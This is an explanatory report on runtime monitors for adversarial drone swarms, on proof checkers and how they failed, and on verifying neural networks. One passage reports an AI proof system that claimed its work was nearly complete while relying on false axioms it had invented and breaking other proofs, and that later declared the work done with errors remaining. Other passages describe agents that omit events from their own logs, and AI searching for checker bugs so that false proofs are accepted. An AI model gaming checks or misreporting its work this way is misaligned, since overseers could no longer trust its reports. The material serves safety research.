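A silent machine may also have left the group. If every machine has to observe its own sector, a departure can leave a sector uncovered. Even a detector that reports perfectly which machines are reachable cannot distinguish a machine that has left from one that an adversary has jammed, because both are unreachable.

Kekatos and colleagues simulated six missions in which one machine either left without a replacement or kept observing its sector while jammed. They counted verdicts in *ticks*, the regular moments at which the monitor must give one. A monitor that treated silence as departure, and stopped expecting reports from that sector, gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated silent machines as members gave none, but it left 27 ticks undecided even though the departure had already determined the verdict. When machines reported their departure as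 a numbered event, the monitor decided all 24 ticks in the departure missions correctly and still returned "unknown" for jammed machines.

Larger systems often have coordinators, which collect reports from nearby machines and forward them. If a coordinator assigns the event numbers, losing it can erase the evidence that events are missing. For example, a coordinator might number ten events but forward only the first six before it is lost. Its successor starts a new sequence, so the monitor receives two unbroken series, with no gap to show that four events are missing.

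In simulations of this failure, the loss stayed hidden for 22 ticks, the rest of the mission. The researchers had originally considered it sufficient for the machines to number their own events, but the loss still stayed hidden for 7 ticks, until the affected machine next reported. Dating the verdicts as well eliminated the false all-clears but delayed verdicts by 4.3 ticks on average.

Dating does not recover the lost reports. The monitor reached no verdict in any of the six runs when machines deleted their copies once the coordinator had confirmed receipt, but it reached one in all six when they kept the copies until the monitor itself had confirmed receipt.

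### Results from the swarm

The main experiment covered three violations: the forbidden profile, radio transmissions above a limit for the whole swarm, and entry into a sensitive zone without authorisation. The researchers ran the mission once without faults, once with the report about the images blocked, and once with one drone jammed. This gave nine incidents:

| Monitor | No fault | One report blocked | One drone jammed | False all-clears |
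|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor on each machine | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 9 |
| Central monitor, best effort | 3 detected | 2 detected | 1 detected | 3 |
| Full protocol | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

The full protocol detected no more violations than the central monitor. Its advantage was that it returned "unknown" in the three cases where the central monitor, which had no such option, gave an all-clear. The figure of nine also depends on the scoring. The separate monitors cannot express a rule about the whole swarm, so the researchers counted an all-clear whenever every machine's monitor reported compliance.

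Without the check for gaps in the numbering, the protocol gave one false all-clear when the adversary blocked a report. Without the monitor's clock, it gave two when the adversary jammed a drone. The protocol raised no false alarms in a harmless mission or in seven legitimate situations that resembled the attacks, such as an authorised collection of all four parts.

Another experiment measured what happens when machines save bandwidth. The summary in this table is the beacon, which takes up 24 bytes, and the monitor checks only for the forbidden profile:

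| What each machine sends | Bytes per machine per period | False all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All event reports and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 ticks | 26 of 69 |
| Half the event reports and the summary | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| The summary only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All event reports, no summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

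Leaving out the summary saved less than 7% of the bandwidth and caused 25 false all-clears. The blocked report covered the machine's last event, so only the highest number in a beacon could have revealed the loss. The monitor also couldn't notice a missing beacon from the jammed drone, because there were no beacons to expect. Leaving out event reports instead kept the monitor from detecting the violation but never caused a false all-clear. The summary's share of the traffic fell as activity increased, from 19% at one event per period to under 2% at sixteen.

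### Where the guarantee ends

The swarm had only four machines, and the new experiments simulated the timing of messages. But the researchers repeated the coordinator test with real messaging software, and dated verdicts again produced no false all-clears. The "true" verdicts came from running essentially the same checking code on the complete trace, so the comparison tests how the system handles missing evidence but would not reveal a mistake in the rules.

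A patient adversary may also stay within the rules as written. If the monitor looks for all four parts of the profile within a certain period, the swarm can collect them more slowly. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues therefore check the mission as a whole, but an adversary could still spread the collection over several missions.

The most important assumption is that each machine's actions are recorded accurately and without omissions. In the simulated attack, the planted note manipulates the language model that plans the actions, but separate, trusted software records what each machine does. The guarantee would not cover an agent that writes its own log and can omit events. Numbering the events would not reveal the omission, because an event the agent never records leaves no gap in the sequence.

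A monitor needs an independent source to detect such omissions. In another test, the machines reported transmitting 800 bytes in total, below the limit of 900, but they had transmitted 1,200. A separate radio receiver measured the true amount and showed that the reports were false. When the adversary jammed the receiver, the monitor returned "unknown".

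## What does a proof of correctness guarantee, and where have verified systems failed?

A proof of correctness establishes in advance that every run of a model of the system satisfies the specification, whereas a monitor's verdict depends on the evidence it receives during a run. A small program can check each step of the proof. Most of the faults researchers have found in verified systems were in parts the proof did not cover, and others were in incorrect specifications.

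### A proof for a one-line limiter

Suppose engineers place a limiter between the pump's neural network and its motor. The network requests a flow rate, and the limiter passes on the smaller of that request and 10 ml per hour:

output = min(request, 10).

The theorem is that the output never exceeds 10, whatever the request. The proof has two cases:

- If the request is 10 or less, the output equals the request, so it is at most 10.
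- If the request is more than 10, the output is exactly 10.

Every number falls into one of these cases, so the proof is complete. The proof treats the network as an arbitrary source of numbers, so it doesn't have to establish anything about the network itself, which would be much harder. If the request is a 64-bit number, testing every value at a billion per second would take 585 years.

People overlook cases, so engineers usually write such proofs in a language that a computer can check. In Lean, which serves both for programs and for proofs, one line is enough:

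`theorem limiter_safe (request : Nat) : min request 10 ≤ 10 := Nat.min_le_right request 10`

The statement comes before := and the proof after it. The proof just applies a theorem from Lean's library. "Nat" means that the request is a whole number, zero or more. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks proofs, works out what the proof establishes and accepts the proof only if this matches the statement, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

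A limiter that always outputs 0 also satisfies the statement, but it would leave the patient without the drug. To rule this out, engineers must also prove that the output equals the request whenever the request is 10 or less.

Even with both theorems, a pump with this limiter can still harm a patient:

| Source of the fault | What happens | Does the flow exceed 10 ml per hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | It sticks open, and fluid flows at 40 ml per hour while the limiter outputs 10 | Yes |
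| Units | The limiter outputs 10, and the motor takes this as 10 ml per minute, or 600 per hour | Yes |
| Compiler | The program that translates the code for the processor turns "min" into "max" | Yes, for any request above 10 |
| Number format | The request is "not a number", a special value that computers use for results such as 0/0 | Possibly |
| Sensor | It reports a false heart rate, and the network requests 9 ml per hour for a patient who needs 2 | No |
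| The limit | 10 ml per hour is too much for a small child | No |

The number format matters because the theorem is about whole numbers, while the real program may use a format for fractions that also includes a special value called "not a number". If the program's code is "if the request is greater than 10, output 10, otherwise output the request", it will output "not a number" whenever that is the request, because a computer treats any "greater than" comparison with that value as false.

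### What else a proof relies on

For larger programs, the *trusted base* (everything a proof relies on but does not prove) is longer. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, lists the typical parts for a project in Lean:

- Lean's logic and the kernel that implements it.
- The specification.
- The tools that translate the program and the specification into Lean.
- Any later processing of the program, such as compilation, which must not change its meaning.
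- The statements of the theorems, with their axioms and hypotheses.
- Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and files, if the program runs in Lean.

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. A hypothesis is a condition that must hold for a theorem to apply. Both are sometimes necessary, but the kernel can accept a proof that relies on a mistaken axiom or hypothesis.

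Formal verification can still be useful when the trusted base is large. The main theorem in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) depends on the researchers' Lean description of the code being correct. While working on the proof, they found that the design needed extra range checks. S-two's engineers also changed the design to increase its security margin.

### Faults in verified software

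In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and compares how different compilers translate them. They reported more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, had a few, but they were in parts the proof didn't cover, such as the code that first reads the program. In about six processor-years of testing, Csmith found no mistranslation in the latest development version of CompCert at the time.

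In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and operating system, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols.

Experts wrote the proofs in both studies, but by early 2026 AI could also write such proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and then proved the result correct. One of the main theorems about the Lean version, called lean-zip, is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

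That theorem alone doesn't prove that the library compresses anything, because it would also hold for a program that copied its input unchanged. It also covers only data that the library itself compressed, but an attacker can send the decompressor any data.

Kiran Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested lean-zip with an AI agent. He removed the theorems and documentation first, so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105.8 million executions in all, and also wrote 48 malicious files based on known weaknesses of zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere:

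- *In Lean's runtime.* To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If a file's header gives its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The program then reads data into a space of 23 bytes and can overwrite neighbouring memory. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- *In the archive parser.* This part of lean-zip reads the headers of ZIP files, and nobody had proved anything about it. It requests as much memory as the header claims to need, so a 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program crash.

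The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the theorems only partly explain it. Lean itself prevents many memory errors, even in unverified programs. Fuzzers of this kind also mainly detect crashes, so they could miss a wrong output.

Faults can also lie inside the verified part. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries that their developers had presented as formally verified. Four were in the specifications and proofs, and they included a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation and a wrong definition of multiplication that other proofs relied on. The other nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but the two projects differed considerably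 in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered.

These counts don't measure how much safer verified code is than unverified code. The researchers chose which projects to search for failures, and nobody searched comparable unverified code as thoroughly.

### Theorems that prove too little

SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine that runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran the program correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 of its basic instructions against the official definition of the RISC-V processor design. According to Gunton's article, an audit with the help of an AI agent later found complete, correct proofs for 51. The other eleven had these problems:

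| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| 6 that load data from memory | The proofs were unfinished, and four of the theorems described the wrong instruction |
| 3 others | There was no theorem |
| 1 comparison | The hypotheses contradicted each other |
| 1 jump | A hypothesis excluded valid inputs, some of which SP1 handled wrongly |

The theorem about the comparison assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem applied to no case. After the auditors corrected the copying mistake that caused this, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so the instruction itself had been correct.

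SP1's jump instruction had a bug. The RISC-V definition adds two numbers to find where the program continues, then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the last step, so it crashed when that digit was 1. The proof missed the bug because its theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, which means the last digit is already zero. RISC-V's standard test suite revealed the problem, and Succinct fixed it in the next release.

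### When the proof checker is wrong

A bug in the kernel may be more serious, because it can affect every theorem the kernel checks. If the kernel accepts a proof of one contradiction, it can accept a proof of anything.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in its kernel. According to the Lean developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

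Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated data types. Lean normally catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel, so the exploit had to send it there directly. A mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, but an AI system searching for any way to get a proof accepted might find it.

The usual remedy is to check the proof again with an independent program. Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of one such program, nanoda, which is written in a different programming language. It passed because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had just fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

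AI systems soon found more bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) for September describe three further ways to prove "false", which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported with the help of the company's internal models:

| Bug in the official checker | Did it affect independent checkers? |
|---|---|
| The kernel combined earlier results about which expressions were equal in a way that its test did not justify | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
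| The kernel continued when it could not work out the type of an expression, instead of rejecting it | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| A counter used in managing memory could overflow, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

A second checker makes it less likely that a false proof will be accepted, but both checkers can miss the same error, just as the independently written programs that Knight and Leveson tested sometimes failed on the same inputs. The risk is greater when an AI system is searching for weaknesses in both checkers.

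Users can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof in Lean that exploited a text-handling function. For a certain input, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean has a shortcut that accepts the result of compiled code as a proof, so the company could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that, anything else. Lean's kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem included an extra one for the shortcut, so a user who read the list would have had a warning.

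### A proof too long to read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released on 20 November 2026 showed how far such checkers can scale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports him as saying that a printed copy would be far too long for any human to check.

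A day later, Lean's community certified it as correct. Its joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds:

1. Experts had carefully examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
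4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on a file containing only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that the code has 175,187 modules and that nanoda checked 1,484,729 separate declarations without finding an error.

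The length of a proof is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to checking it. But the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up only a few lines of Lean, apart from the definitions it uses, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century. Few programs have a specification that is so short and so widely agreed on.

### The cost of proofs and specifications

Proofs about software used to take an enormous amount of work. The original proof of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took around 20 person-years and was complete in 2009.

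AI has quickly reduced the effort needed to produce verified software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On a simpler task in Dafny, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. By May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) reported that its agent had solved every problem in Verina, a different benchmark for verified code.

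AI can also write proofs for software that people use every day. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) built CryptoProver and applied it to curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses. It wrote the proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's original developers had needed three people and five months. The times are not directly comparable, because the researchers had already supplied the main specifications, a library of trusted facts and the order in which to prove things.

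An earlier version of the system showed why proofs written by AI need strict checks. It reported completing 97.1% of the work, but an audit found that 11 of its "proofs" relied on axioms it had invented, ten of which were false for some inputs. One axiom stated, in effect, that any sequence of bytes was the correct compressed form of any point on a curve. Another five proofs broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The instructions had forbidden both, but no software enforced them.

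Software had enforced only one rule, that the specifications must not change, and that rule was never broken. The researchers therefore added automatic checks that also reject new axioms and damage to other modules. When they gave the same AI model the task without these checks or their other tools, it reported that the work was complete while seven errors remained. After the false axioms were removed, the model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties in a fresh session for $45.

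In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents, under human direction, had written a proof about Signal's core cryptographic code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the proof took four weeks. The agents worked on the compiled program, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof has about 6.5 million lines and depends on some 26,000 lines describing the security goals and the processor's behaviour, which people have to trust. It also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components work as described.

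Most of the effort in verifying Signal's encryption protocol went into specifications rather than proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

A kernel can check whether a proof is valid, but no program can fully check whether a specification expresses what people want, because what they want isn't in a form the program can read. AI can draft the specification, but the draft may repeat the program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models given both an English description and the code. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak or that followed the code instead of the description. For example, if a programmer had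 mistakenly typed min(request, 100) into the pump's limiter, a model might specify that the output never exceeds 100, and the proof would succeed.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which specifications that a language model wrote for Java programs caught one in eight of a set of real bugs. Such specifications are useful for finding bugs, but they miss far too many to establish that a program meeting them is correct.

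Engineers can test a specification by checking whether it rejects programs they know are bad. The limiter that always outputs 0 is one such program. DeepMind's researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases their system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification covers those two bugs, but much weaker evidence that it covers kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

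Testing the finished program remains useful. Inc. Russia reports that the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found further flaws in the verified code with its own tests. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but SP1's jump instruction is an independent example.

### Can anyone prove a program correct?

Two well-known papers argued that program verification could not deliver what its supporters promised. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, discussed it, simplified it and used it in their own work, and rarely because of a formal derivation. They argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would read them, so errors would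 survive.

Proof checkers address much of this. People don't have to read every step of a proof if they have good reason to trust the checker, and they can examine the checker in the way De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Its kernel is a small program that many people read, reimplement and attack, and this scrutiny exposed the bugs of 2026. The Lean community took only a day to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human had read.

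Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a proof of 17 million lines helps little with that until someone explains its ideas. A hospital mainly needs to know that the statement proved about its pump is true and that it was the right one to prove.

The objection is stronger for specifications, which people still have to read. In the same paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that specifications of real programs would be as long and complicated as the programs themselves. SP1's theorems were public for months before the audit exposed their mistakes, although anyone who read the comparison theorem closely could have seen that its hypotheses contradicted each other.

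The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, from a program running on a physical machine. A proof can establish that min(request, 10) never exceeds 10, but not that a particular chip will send the right voltage to a motor. Only observation can support a claim about the chip, and it never gives the certainty of a proof.

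Many computer scientists replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Calculations for a bridge's design also assume that the steel is as strong as the engineer believes, and they are still useful. With a proof, engineers need evidence that the chip compares and copies numbers as its manual describes, rather than evidence about how the limiter handles each of 2⁶⁴ possible requests. The same evidence about the chip applies to every other program that runs on it.

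Fetzer's argument rules out calling a program "proved correct" without stating the assumptions behind the proof. The theorem that lean-zip returns the original data was still true when a 156-byte file crashed the program.

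## How much of an AI system can be formally verified?

The proof for the pump's limiter did not depend on the neural network. Proving something about the network itself is harder, but software can do it for some networks with as many as 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), if the requirement is precise and covers a small range of inputs. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters, and most of what people want from them has no precise definition. A proof about AI that acts in the physical world also needs a model of that world.

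### A network with two units

A neural network consists mostly of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total, z. A common choice is the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two units, a and b, and its output is their sum:

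- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output = a + b

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. So a and b each lie between 0 and 1.
3. So the output lies between 0 and 2.

This upper bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. Interval arithmetic treats a and b separately, so it allows both to be 1 at once, which is impossible.

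Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then b is 0 and a is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then a is 0 and b is x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1.

The output therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the requirement. No upper bound smaller than 1 would be correct, because the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of exactly 1.

### Why exact methods branch

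Once the case of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find its largest value. But each ReLU has two cases, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Exact tools avoid most of these combinations, because within a small range of inputs many units are always positive or always 0. No known method avoids this exponential growth for every network, though.

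In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, like the problem of finding the best history buffer. Such a proof can work by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, someone has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause on a list is true. One clause might be "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

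max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's inputs can also take values such as ½, which mean nothing in the puzzle. To rule these out, the network adds x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can reach 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

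Anyone who finds an input that leads to a forbidden output can convince others by running the network on that input. But if no such input exists, the shortest proof of that may be extremely long.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many actual networks are easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. Its problems included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each solved all of them.

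### How current tools bound and branch

The best tools calculate tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, so that they have to split less often. One way is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units of the small network gives

a + b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel out, which gives the exact bound without any splitting. Unlike interval arithmetic, the lines preserve the fact that a rises when b falls.

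Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is never above the ReLU, so it can be used for a lower bound. Some values of α give tighter bounds than others. With α = 1 for a and α = 0 for b, the output is at least x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1. With the same α for both units, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in both 2025 and 2026, searches for good values of α. The β in its name refers to a method for including the split cases in these bounds.

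In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer, so tools still have to split. A typical tool proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
2. If it finds none, it calculates linear bounds. If these prove the requirement, it stops.
3. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by the sign of one unit's total or by dividing the range of one input.
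4. It repeats these steps for each part until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

This procedure is called *branch and bound*. With enough time and exact arithmetic, it can always reach an answer for a ReLU network, because after enough splits the network is linear on every remaining part.

### From aircraft to images

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was an early success for formal verification. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. One required property is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

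The original checks of ten such properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, each tool had 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139, though it also ran without a graphics processor.

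Each of these ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. A network could satisfy all of them and still guide an aircraft into a collision through a series of turns, so engineers also have to analyse the network and the aircraft together.

Across the main part of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. But almost a third of these problems involved tiny networks that classify sentences, so the percentage is a poor guide to larger ones. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give results for the largest network. This table shows how α,β-CROWN did on a selection of problems:

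| Networks | Year | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 2026 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 2026 | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 2026 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Object recognition from a moving camera | 2026 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 categories | 2026 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
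| Small vision transformers | 2025 | about 70,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16, a photo classifier | 2025 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Of 200 problems about photo classifiers with 100 categories, the same tool solved 129 in the 2025 contest and 160 in the 2026 contest.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but the tool failed to decide more than a third of their problems. This is partly because transformers use more complicated operations than ReLUs. The designers had also removed the transformer problems that basic methods could solve, while some of the VGG16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. Language models are also transformers, and the vision transformers in this contest had only two or three layers.

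Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One test used networks that sort photos into ten categories, and allowed every colour value to change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network trained for verification classified 83.5% of photos correctly, and for 66.0% the verification tool α,β-CROWN could also prove that no permitted change would alter the answer. When the training and the test allowed changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider network for the 2-step test was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool could give this proof for only 60.3% of photos, partly because it ran out of time on 14%, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

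AI can also write the verification tools. Two researchers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in a 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers.

### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Verification tools are programs and can contain bugs. The α,β-CROWN team designed 50 problems for the 2025 contest to test for such bugs. Each problem had a hidden counterexample that ordinary searches were unlikely to find, so none of the properties held. One tool nevertheless reported 12 of them as proved, and another reported 18. The contest organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematical proofs.

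Rounding is another source of false proofs. Many verification methods treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers store them with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. A network adds thousands of numbers, and different chips may add them in different orders. Kaulen and colleagues found that a network given the same input could break a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another.

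These differences are tiny, but they matter when an output is close to its limit. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to systematically find images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that it would classify them correctly.

Accepting approximate counterexamples also means that a proof and a disproof of the same requirement can both be correct. Suppose the two-unit network's output must stay below 1.0000005. It does, because its maximum is 1. But if a judge allows an error of 0.000001, the inputs 1 and 0 still count as a counterexample. For the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues therefore ran each counterexample in a fixed software environment. A counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it broke the original requirement with no error allowed. This makes the judging reproducible, but the fixed environment also rounds its numbers.

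Engineers can deal with rounding by proving a stricter requirement. If they can show that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.1, proving that the exact output is at most 1.4 also proves that the computed output is at most 1.5. Some tools round every bound outwards to account for rounding errors. It is easy to add a safety margin to the pump's flow limit, but harder to find one for a classifier whose two highest scores are almost equal.

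### Requirements that nobody can write down

Most of the image problems in the contest concern stability. For an image x and a small number ε, the requirement is:

The network gives every image x′ the same label as x if each value in x′ differs from the corresponding value in x by at most ε.

Every term in this statement has an exact meaning, so a tool can check it. But the statement does not require the label to be correct, and it covers only images that are almost identical to x. In the moving-camera problems, for example, some movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

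A car's passengers want something much closer to "the network recognises every pedestrian". To prove that, someone would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write such a definition, which is why engineers train a network for the task. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by the American computer scientist Rajeev Alur, calls such requirements semantic properties and says that formal verification often cannot handle them. It also criticises research on robustness for concentrating on small changes to pixels, when real cameras encounter rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

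A second network can partly replace the missing definition. In one set of contest problems, a generator network creates pictures of a car at a given distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay close to the distance given to the generator. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of 21 problems, found counterexamples for 12 and left one undecided. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but not a real photograph that the generator could never produce, such as one of a car on its roof.

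The sentence classifiers in the table attempt to do the same for language. One of them has to recognise when a user asks whether it is a robot. A language model first turns such a question and many variations of it into lists of 30 numbers. The researchers then draw the smallest box around these points in 30-dimensional space, and the tool has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new way of asking the question may produce a point outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may not matter, because it may not correspond to any sentence.

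"The assistant gives no harmful advice" is even harder. People disagree about what counts as harm. The same advice can help one person and injure another, and the assistant may lack information about who is asking. Engineers could train a network to classify advice as harmful or harmless, then try to prove that it never classifies the assistant's answers as harmful. But even with such a proof, the assistant could still give harmful advice that the network misclassifies as harmless.

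### What probabilistic guarantees offer

If a network is too large for a proof, engineers can instead bound the probability of a large change in its output. In the simplest form of one method, *conformal prediction*, they run the network on 999 random inputs from the permitted range and record how far each moves the output from its normal value. The chance that another random input will move the output further than all 999 did is at most 1 in 1,000. This works for a network of any size because it only requires running the network.

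Such a guarantee allows for rare failures, but the contest's rules treat a single failure as a violation. In 2025 the tool NNV, which uses conformal prediction on some problems, reported 190 of 200 properties of photo classifiers as true. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's results were wrong. SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs, reported 795 of the 1,080 properties of sentence classifiers as true. Only 433 were, so at least 362 of its results were wrong.

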